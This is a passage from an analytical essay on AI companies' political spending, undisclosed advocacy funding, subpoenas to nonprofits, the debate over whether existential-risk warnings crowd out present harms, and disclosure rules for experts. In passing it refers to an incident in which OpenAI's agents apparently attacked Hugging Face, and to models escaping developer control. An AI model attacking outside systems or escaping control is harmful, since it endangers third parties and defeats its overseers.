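| Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz | $75.8 million received by its main super PAC by 30 June |
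| Public First | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic, announced in February |
| Guardrails Alliance | Seven OpenAI employees | $741,778 received by 30 June |

The Guardrails Alliance is a much smaller super PAC that supports stricter rules for frontier companies. Seven current OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000, including $200,000 from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. The three other donors whose gifts are known gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe said that years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Fearn presents the donations as a revolt by researchers against their own president, but they are better evidence of Cerón Uribe's commitment than of opinion among OpenAI's staff, although people who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates who favoured regulation.

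One of those candidates was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, while groups that favoured safeguards spent more than $19 million in his support. He narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future may have hurt him, but the side that spent more lost, so the result is poor evidence that AI money can win a seat. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to the issue of AI.

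After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributed a change of tactics among AI super PACs to a backlash from both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the federal filings behind that article. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in hand.

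These sums are small beside American election spending as a whole. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* counts $777 million of outside money in the House and Senate primaries and $3.2 billion in general-election races with a declared winner. By that count, the two AI networks accounted for about 7 per cent of the primary money. But a national share can understate their influence, because a legislator who sees one colleague face an $8 million campaign may decide to avoid regulating AI, and no filing would record that decision.

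### Whether "the industry" has one interest

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and leaders have given more than $180 million to allied political groups. The centre, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, says these donors want candidates who will advance their preferred policies. That is true of each donor, but the total combines money from Anthropic and Brockman, who funded opposite sides. The total therefore measures how much the donors care about AI policy, but not how far they agree.

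OpenAI is divided too. After employees questioned the company's relationship with Leading the Future at a meeting in May, OpenAI said that Brockman had donated to the network in a personal capacity and that the company did not control it. The distinction matters legally, but Brockman runs OpenAI with Altman, and his fortune depends largely on the company. Voters can reasonably treat his donations as evidence of what one of OpenAI's leaders wants, without assuming that its research staff want the same.

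The companies share an interest on some questions. According to Amodei, every large company disliked SB 1047 in its original form. Both Leading the Future and Anthropic's leaked draft favoured federal rules, and the draft would have overridden some state laws. None of the large donors is likely to fund a campaign to shut down frontier companies. A claim about what "the industry" wants is therefore safer when it concerns a specific rule, such as a ban on new models, than when it covers government policy as a whole.

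Two well-funded networks can argue for months about safety tests while neither spends anything on copyright or working conditions, so their rivalry does not guarantee that the public hears both sides of every issue. Groups without rich supporters then have to compete with both networks for attention.

### A children's coalition with an undisclosed sponsor

Campaign filings identify many donors, but groups can make the money harder to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. Public First Action, on the other side, does not have to name its donors, though Anthropic announced its gift to the group.

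Policy campaigns can also fail to disclose their sponsors. Early in 2026 the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety organisations to endorse proposals on children's use of AI. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition and OpenAI was funding it, according to Wilkins's article *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, which is based on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. Organisers said the coalition's messages gave no sign of OpenAI's involvement. One organiser described "a very grimy feeling", and at least two groups withdrew their support when they found out.

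OpenAI funded the coalition that sought the nonprofits' endorsements. The headline of Wilkins's article wrongly implies that it funded the nonprofits themselves. Wilkins writes that the proposals resembled OpenAI-backed California legislation that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and that the company wanted to forestall tougher state laws, but he offers no document to establish that motive.

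In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was joining Common Sense Media, an established children's advocacy group, behind a single California ballot measure, which it said would give children strong protection from harmful uses of AI. The announcement does not excuse leaving OpenAI's name out of a request for support, even though anyone who followed the issue closely could have known where the company stood. An endorsement from a child safety group impresses legislators because the group has nothing to gain from OpenAI's success, and a group that does not know who is asking cannot judge whether it is being used.

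### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit campaigning for SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoena was one of those OpenAI sent to nonprofits during its lawsuit with Musk over the company's restructuring.

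Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to support Musk's side in court and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Those points may justify questions about money from Musk, which Calvin said Encode had never received, but not questions about what Encode told legislators on SB 53, a bill unrelated to OpenAI's corporate structure.

A subpoena can burden a critic even if a court later narrows it or the critic has nothing to hide. The critic has to search years of messages and pay a lawyer to decide which to hand over. Issuing a subpoena is a minor legal expense for OpenAI, but answering one can take a small group's staff away from their campaign in the last weeks before a vote. People may also become reluctant to write to the group if they think a company will read their messages. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that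 the subpoenas did not "seem great".

The evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI meant to silence anyone, and SB 53 became law the following month. Encode also didn't become a partisan of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked a year later, Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry".

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Federal agencies also invite written comments from anyone, and companies could use the comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that few others can check. Legal scholars call this information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They started with 13,698 comments, removed very short and duplicate ones, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

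In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies speak from experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

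Companies were also not unusual in citing themselves. About 5 per cent of the commenters studied accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. These 38 commenters were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade bodies. Where Tran and colleagues could identify who wrote the cited research, 40 per cent of the works cited by universities were the university's own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. This is inconsistent with their statement at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses stood out in a narrower way, since 64 per cent of the research they cited from their own staff had not yet been peer reviewed.

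The study provides useful evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with citations. Its description of civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to officials, is less well supported. Tran and colleagues counted sources but did not examine how commenters used them, so a group that cited thirty papers on one side of a question would seem to draw on broader evidence than a company that cited five papers covering both sides. A company's account of how its own system fails may also be more valuable to a regulator than a long list of published articles, but it would not count as a citation.

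Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals had not yet led to rules. Their data also cover only what commenters were willing to say publicly. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act and Anthropic's draft bill went directly to officials and legislators, and the public saw them only because journalists obtained copies.

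## Critics outside the industry and the claim that present harms are crowded out

Universities and campaign groups cite more evidence to regulators than companies do, but many people who work in them think they are losing the more basic argument over which of AI's harms the public discusses. They argue that when company leaders choose the topic, people discuss a catastrophe that may never happen instead of surveillance, discrimination, poor working conditions, pollution and war.

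### What the critics object to

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, is among the best-known of these critics. On 29 September 2026, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, Gebru said technology leaders were marketing their products as "superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). In her view, they were lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing law, and the result was regulatory capture. But President Trump had called the risks a hoax two weeks earlier, so his administration may have needed little persuading to keep the standards voluntary.

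Gebru also thinks that talk of models going "rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the machine. In a WIRED interview, which Dave Moskovitz (2026; not the donor Dustin Moskovitz) quoted on Mastodon, she asked whether a bridge can decide to collapse. When a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly warns that describing AI systems as if they were people can obscure the human decisions behind them. Gebru also pointed out that bridge builders need permits, and the licence Sam Altman requested in 2023 would have been a kind of permit, so her comparison doesn't count against everything executives have proposed.

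Other critics name specific harms that they think get too little attention. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that people were again discussing existential risk while "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her main example was military AI, which she said was already killing people. According to the ABC News version of the report, she also mentioned data centres, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking incidents. Hacking is an odd example of a neglected subject, because Amodei built his September essay around a hacking incident. Her military example is stronger. Briefly's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* notes that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. That change received little attention in the autumn's warnings.

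Trade unions made this complaint before the first global AI safety summit in 2023. Britain's Trades Union Congress helped organise an open letter to Rishi Sunak, which the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, also signed. The letter said the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and gave the example of people losing their jobs because of an algorithmic decision. It also objected that companies building the most advanced systems were helping to shape the rules.

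Some critics object mainly to whose lives are treated as important. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued that AI already threatens low-paid workers, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her as saying that waiting for a threat to "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then. This argument is about moral priorities, and it could be right even if stories about extinction drew no attention away from other issues.

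*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related argument on behalf of poorer countries. It says that wealthy countries' concern with existential risk encourages investment in the digital economy at the expense of people who are already suffering, and cites organised misinformation in Kenya that predates today's language models. But it also says that the usual Western list of immediate harms describes the global South's problems poorly, so a Kenyan critic might find both sides of the debate in San Francisco too focused on Western concerns.

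In the most sweeping criticism, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism and effective altruism. At a Truthdig event, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Émile Torres said that individual thinkers had links to so many of these schools that listing each link was unmanageable. Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Their history may explain why certain donors and executives became interested in superintelligence, but it cannot show whether superintelligence would be dangerous. They recommend building systems for defined tasks that engineers can make safe, which many people worried about extinction would welcome.

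Critics outside the industry also disagree about the danger itself. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis challenges two publications that, in El Louadi's account, present the destruction or obsolescence of humanity as almost certain within a decade. But one of them, *AI 2027*, includes an alternative ending in which people keep control. El Louadi also wrote the article eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that evidence was not yet available.

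By contrast, *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), published on the Indian site Newslaundry, suggests that the leaders calling for a slowdown might be self-serving but warns that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The Vatican took a similarly broad view in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments issued in January 2025. The note criticises the surveillance of workers, AI's use of energy and water, and autonomous weapons. It also says that the possibility of such technology threatening humanity's survival "demands serious attention".

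### Intent, attention and policy

People who call existential risk a distraction may mean that leaders intend to distract the public, that public attention has moved away from present harms, or that laws and budgets have shifted away from them. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a sincere warning can still draw news coverage away from other subjects, and a deliberate attempt to distract the public can fail.

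The headline of Gebru's WIRED interview quotes her as saying that the talk of doom is "meant to distract us", which is a claim about intent. Showing intent requires evidence of what leaders planned, such as internal messages or testimony from speechwriters. Amodei's record is evidence against the claim in his case, since he was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no company to protect.

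Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues from timing. The September warnings came as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and some people were calling for bans on AI in classrooms. But they also came just after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the timing fits an honest explanation equally well. Lennard writes that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid known harms, whatever the executives believe, so her argument does not depend on bad intentions. She is essentially alleging a conflict of interest, which is much easier to defend than alleging a plot.

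Some technology leaders have made the distraction argument themselves. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. Meta was giving away the weights of its language models at the time, and rules based on catastrophic risk might have stopped it from doing so. The suspicion that executives talk about extinction for commercial reasons therefore applies equally to executives who discourage such talk.

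To show that a warning about extinction drew attention away from present harms, a researcher needs to know how much coverage those harms would have received without it. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI each month, of which 20 concern discrimination or surveillance. After a famous executive warns of extinction, it publishes 150 a month, including 40 about extinction and 25 about discrimination or surveillance. Coverage of present harms has risen by a quarter, but its share has fallen from 20 to about 17 per cent. Critics could cite the share and defenders the total, but neither figure would show the warning's effect. The warning displaced five articles on present harms if the newspaper would otherwise have published 30, but added five if it would have published 20.

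To show that concern about catastrophe has drawn policymakers' attention away from present harms, a researcher would have to identify a bill, budget or investigation that officials dropped or weakened, and then establish that this concern was the reason. Lobbying, a change of government or a lack of money could have the same effect.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

The best evidence on attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

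One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

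As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance alone, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

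| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Under 1% |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 22% |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 56% |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 37% |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 71% |
| Impact if they happened, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 5.1% |
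| Impact if they happened, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 67% |

Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one of those is statistically significant. If reading about extinction made people forget about bias or job losses, most of the changes should have been decreases. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in Study 3 also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

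The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, because it is the largest change in the table and only just missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Study 3 was larger and did not replicate it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3 makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely among Americans. But half of the participants in Study 2 were British and Study 3 had none, so it could not test whether the British participants had caused the fall.

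Hoes did not seem to want to defend people who worry about extinction, since she called it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results on X. Her statement for the University of Zurich is more careful than the paper's title. She said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The design of the experiments limits what they can show about displacement. The control group read nothing, so the stories about extinction did not replace any others. On a real front page or at a real hearing, extinction might take the place of facial recognition, and people cannot become concerned about a harm they never hear of. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could rate them all as serious, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose which to address. They also saw only five headlines on one occasion, far fewer than they would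 see in months of news. The experiments did not test whether a warning has more effect when it comes from a famous chief executive.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

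### What governments and funders did after 2023

No published study appears to have isolated how the 2023 warnings affected newsrooms, legislatures or funders. But what those institutions did afterwards can still rule out the simplest versions of the claim.

The British summit of November 2023 is the critics' best example. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with dangerous misuse, sudden advances in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered issues ranging from election disruption to bias. The organisers said other processes were already dealing with wider social harms. In February 2025 the government gave the institute that grew out of the summit a new name, the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

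That looks like displacement of policy, because a public body explicitly dropped its work on one present harm. But the institute's new programme also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too. The government justified the change on grounds of national security and crime, and it was trying to stay close to a new American administration that disliked talk of bias. Concern about extinction may have helped create an institute in which work on bias had a weak position, but other political pressures could explain the decision to drop it.

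A British House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. However, the committee said catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

The claim that warnings about extinction crowd out present harms fits American policy less well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed a summer of such warnings, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. It also dealt with civil rights, privacy, fraud and the treatment of workers. President Trump revoked the order, including both sets of measures, in January 2025.

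Legislators kept working on the present harms of AI during the debate about extinction. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, though its legislators later postponed it, while California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the main state bill on catastrophic risk. Congress's Take It Down Act of 2025 covered intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 49 state laws on AI by 2023 and 131 in 2024, many of them about deepfakes. These counts don't measure how strong the laws are, and present harms might have received still more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

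Funders also kept paying for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. These donors are mostly different from those who fund AI safety, so a grant for work on extinction does not usually come out of a budget for work on discrimination. The two kinds of work could compete more directly for public research money, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has supported both. Parviainen, in *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a programme on fairness in AI to which the NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million. That is comparable with the $10.9 million AI safety programme the NSF ran with Open Philanthropy.

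The November 2026 midterm elections were another test of whether the executives' warnings had drawn attention away from data centres. If they had, opposition should have weakened, but voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure on the ballot. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. In October, a "People's AI Assembly" had filled its hall and balconies for speakers including the former competition regulator Lina Khan and the Indian writer Arundhati Roy, according to a summary on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. Local residents worry about water and electricity bills whatever a chief executive says about superintelligence, so the votes are a weak test of whether the warnings crowd out concern about less visible harms such as biased hiring software.

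Some people who work on existential risk now fear that present harms will crowd out their subject. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that safety advocates in the North Carolina and California primaries were at odds with progressives who gave existential risk little weight. It also quotes an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders who accused traditional AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development". The two fears could both be justified if extinction dominates summits while electricity bills dominate local elections, but neither side's sense of neglect proves that the other is winning.

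### How people worried about catastrophe reply

People who fear catastrophe reply first that many independent scientists share their fear, as the survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander cited suggests. But even sincere warnings can crowd out discussion of present harms, because a professor who believes them can take up as much of a committee's time as an executive who gives them out of self-interest.

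They also argue that extreme harm deserves attention even when it is unlikely. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply by the philosopher Huw Price, holds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk with Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, so he has a stake in the subject's importance. The principle is sound, but it does not determine how much attention an unlikely disaster should get when other people are certainly being harmed. It is also of little use to someone who, like El Louadi, disputes the probability itself.

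A more practical reply is that the two sets of concerns overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing systems could increase existential risks from other sources. Some rules would also help with both sets of concerns. Whistleblower protections help employees report either a biased lending model or a dangerous flaw in a frontier model, and liability for harm gives companies a reason to be careful with both kinds of model. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her comments in WIRED, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, rejects claims of extinction as unsubstantiated but points to the rigorous standards and methods of the established field of risk assessment. Many people who fear extinction also want companies to meet such standards.

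Measures against catastrophic risks and measures against present harms overlap only partly. A test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon will not show whether it rejects job applicants unfairly. California's SB 53 applies only to the largest developers, but a small firm's software can also discriminate against thousands of people. Officials who can fund only one team of testers must still decide what it looks for, and their advisers can influence that decision.

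Finally, defenders say that present harms already have laws, regulators and campaigns, whereas in 2023 hardly any law dealt with a model escaping its developer's control. Gebru would agree with part of this, since she complains that companies want to avoid liability under existing laws. The remaining disagreement is about enforcement. Facebook's housing advertisements showed that an old law can go unapplied to a new technology for years, so a law against discrimination does not mean that the problem gets enough attention.

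### The critics' own interests

Critics who speak as independent experts can have conflicts of interest too. Gebru directs an institute that relies on grants for work on AI's present effects. Her book *Deep Unlearning* came out in 2026, and she won a Right Livelihood Award the same year. If the public decided that extinction was the main danger, her institute would probably find it harder to raise money, and she would lose some of her standing. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) introduces her partly through her dispute with Google, and that dispute gives her a personal reason to think badly of a large AI company. These secondary interests all favor the claim that present harms are being crowded out.

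The critics' interests are also far smaller than an executive's. The Ford Foundation's 2023 grant, which paid for two years of an institute's work, was tiny compared with an Anthropic co-founder's stake. According to Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), Gebru has said that the first thing American science needs is funding free of corporations and the military. That would remove one kind of conflict, but the foundations that would presumably replace the companies have preferences too.

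Academic AI ethics is closer to the industry than its criticism of the industry suggests. Parviainen describes a "virtue economy" in which university laboratories supply ethical credibility and technology companies buy it. In 2023 a company could sponsor the FAccT conference for $75,000 and receive a spoken acknowledgement and logo placement. Parviainen notes that researchers can benefit from such money and remain free to criticise, which suits everyone involved. An ethics researcher with a Google grant who says that talk of extinction serves Google's interests should therefore disclose the grant, even though it may well give the researcher a reason to criticise Google less harshly.

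Former employees have more complicated interests. Khlaaf was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, and her profession would gain influence if governments adopted its methods for AI. Techmeme's *Frontier AI labs' policies around military use of their AI tools* records Shoker's view that AI companies' policies on military use are vague enough to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. She is now a fellow at a Berkeley laboratory that studies risk and security, where her work will seem more important if people worry about military AI. Both women also know from experience how a frontier company handles these questions, which is a good reason to listen to them. If either still owned OpenAI shares, her criticism would be more credible because it would go against her financial interest.

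Unions are in a different position because they speak openly for their members. When a union leader tells a legislator that protecting jobs should take priority over preventing human extinction, the legislator knows whose interests the leader represents.

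## Disclosure rules and stronger safeguards

An audience can take a speaker's interests into account only if it knows about them, whether the speaker is an executive, a professor or a union leader. How much speakers must disclose depends mostly on where they speak. A chief executive may have to list every share in one document but disclose nothing in another published the same week.

### What each venue requires

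The table covers the main places where technology leaders and researchers address lawmakers or the public. The legislative, lobbying, tax and securities rules are American.

| Where | What the speaker must disclose | Who sees it | Penalty for an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Relevant financial ties from the past three years (*Nature*), four (*PNAS*) or five (*Science*) | Readers | Usually a correction, rarely a retraction |
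| NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | Funding for the paper and related financial interests from the past three years | Readers of accepted papers | At the organisers' discretion |
| House testimony | Related federal and foreign-government money from the past three years, and posts in interested organisations | The public | None fixed |
| Senate testimony | Nothing, under any rule for the whole chamber | Nobody | None |
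| Lobbying register | Clients, spending, and the bills and agencies involved | The public, every quarter | Fines of up to $200,000, and prison for corrupt violations |
| Charity tax return | Income, spending, grants and top salaries, without donors' names | The public | Daily fines |
| Share prospectus | Insiders' shareholdings and their large deals with the company | Investors | Lawsuits and action by the securities regulator |
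| Newspaper opinion page | Whatever the editor requests | Readers | A correction or editor's note |
| Own website or a podcast | Nothing | Nobody | None |

Because the journals' time limits differ, an author whose last consulting fee from Google came four and a half years ago must declare it in *Science* but not in *Nature* or *PNAS*. Enforcement is weak at all three because editors rarely check what authors tell them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues noted that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people the company had funded, while a search of a large database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. Since one figure counts people and the other counts papers, the gap does not show how many authors failed to disclose. More tellingly, they found authors who disclosed industry funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. They attributed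 this to the habits of the field and did not suspect deliberate concealment.

One proposal is to treat a missing disclosure like any other breach of publishing ethics. Journals would have to retract papers with undisclosed interests, could remove reviewers who failed to disclose theirs from the reviewer pool, and would share a database of interests to prevent honest mistakes. The database is a good idea, since a researcher could declare a tie once and every editor could see it. Mandatory retraction is harder to defend because it would remove sound findings from the literature along with unsound ones, when a prominent correction would give readers the missing information.

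Conferences collect a good deal of information about authors' employers and recent collaborators, but mostly to avoid sending papers to reviewers who know the authors. This helps keep the selection of papers fair but does little to help readers find out who funded the research.

The US House of Representatives wrote its disclosure rule to expose witnesses who depended on federal grants, and later extended it to foreign money. A witness from an AI company must therefore report a related Pentagon contract but need not disclose shares worth billions. The Senate has no equivalent rule. When Sam Altman testified there in May 2023, senators learned about his finances only because Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he had "no equity in OpenAI". OpenAI said on its website that he had an indirect interest through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor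 he used to run. The sum was apparently small, but a written form would have been more likely to reveal it than a brief exchange.

Lobbying reports have two large gaps. Companies must name the bills they lobbied on but need not say which side they took, so the reports would not have revealed OpenAI's or Anthropic's position on a clause. The law also exempts anyone whose lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their working time for a client, so a chief executive who meets a dozen senators will rarely count as a lobbyist.

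Charities' tax returns are much more useful for tracing where money goes than where it comes from, because the public copy leaves out donors' names. Private foundations, however, must name their large donors and every grant, so a researcher can sometimes find out who supports a charity by searching foundations' returns. This fails if the money passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at an intermediary charity from which the donor recommends grants.

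The prospectus is the most complete document because investors can sue over what it leaves out. It can also be franker about danger than a company's advertising. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a Reuters report that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots and said that autonomous abilities could increase the potential for harm. But a prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares, and few legislators or newspaper readers will open one to find out how a proposed law might affect the company.

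### Essays and podcasts

Dario Amodei published both of his essays on pacing on his own website. They called for rules that could easily move Anthropic's share price, but no American disclosure rule required him to mention his stake in those rules. The lobbying law explicitly exempts speeches, articles and broadcasts to the public, so Marc Andreessen can also attack regulation on a podcast without it counting as lobbying.

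Governments should be slow to attach conditions to political speech, and a register of every shareholder who voices an opinion would be useless. US securities law still requires executives of listed companies to report their share trades within two business days, and they can be punished for misleading investors anywhere, including online. Elon Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million in 2018 to settle a case about his posts on taking the company private. But that law punishes false statements, and an essay that contains none can still leave readers unaware of what its author stands to gain.

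Editors and podcast hosts could fill much of the gap without legislation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that technology reporters should routinely ask scientists whether they have received industry money or resources, and the same question would suit executives and campaigners. Fortune did something like this in November 2026 when it published *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article on the weaknesses of AI auditing. Readers learn from a one-sentence note above the article that Avani Desai's firm sells the services it discusses.

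### Representative Khanna's roundtable

In February 2024 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, invited 22 academics to a private meeting on AI at the Capitol. He told the Washington Post that they would "bring some objectivity" to a debate in which corporate leaders were telling Congress how to regulate technology. The Tech Transparency Project's *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars* reported that 15 of them had ties to large technology companies. Khanna had not mentioned these ties, and his office did not respond to the group's request for comment.

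The number depends on a very broad definition. The project counted people who had worked or consulted for a company or received research funding from one, but also people linked to an organisation that had taken money from a company or a technology executive. Some of the ties are substantial:

- Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, had Meta as a consulting client and had influenced the creation of its Oversight Board.
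- Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, received $690,000 from Microsoft in 2021 for research on automated decisions.
- Erik Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford had received support from Google and from the investment fund of Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt.

Other ties are remote. Lawrence Lessig is on the list partly because technology companies fund Creative Commons, a licensing organisation he founded, but he said he had stopped chairing its board in 2007 and had raised no money for it since. Ayanna Howard had been a visiting researcher at Microsoft in 2016, too long ago to require a declaration even under the rules of *Science*. Sarah Myers West runs the AI Now Institute, which started with company money, later refused it, and now campaigns against the companies. Counting West and Feldman equally therefore gives little indication of how the discussion was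 likely to lean.

An ordinary disclosure form would probably have missed the most interesting case. Days after the meeting, Kristian Lum, then at the University of Chicago, announced that she had joined Google DeepMind. Forms usually cover past and present ties, but a job someone hopes to get may influence them more than one they left years ago. Nothing in the report suggests that Lum said anything at the meeting to please a future employer.

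Several participants defended their arrangements. Ajunwa said the Microsoft gift came with no obligations and that academics should use industry resources for research that benefits the public. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who was listed for an unpaid post at a think tank that received company funding, said the Centre accepted no money from for-profit companies. Lessig was working on a scheme for academics to certify that they took no money likely to cast doubt on their research.

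These answers may well be right about the individuals, and the Tech Transparency Project acknowledges that many of them are respected experts and that some have criticised the industry. The project belongs to the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog that Google criticised in 2017 for taking money from Oracle. Khanna's mistake was to promise objectivity without disclosing the experts' ties. The House rule did not apply because the meeting was not a hearing, and it would have revealed little about company grants anyway. A page listing each guest's employers, clients and funders for the past five years would have let people outside the room judge for themselves and shown how Feldman's tie differed from Lessig's.

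### A jar of coins

Disclosure can also change what advisers say. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in an experiment with about 150 students, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars, seeing each jar for only about ten seconds from roughly a metre away. The other students, the advisers, could study each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They suggested a figure to the estimators, who earned more for accurate guesses.

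The researchers divided the advisers into three groups. Advisers in the first group earned more when their estimator guessed accurately. Those in the other two had a conflict of interest because they earned more when their estimator guessed high. The estimators knew how their adviser was paid in only one of these two groups.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess | Difference |
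|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
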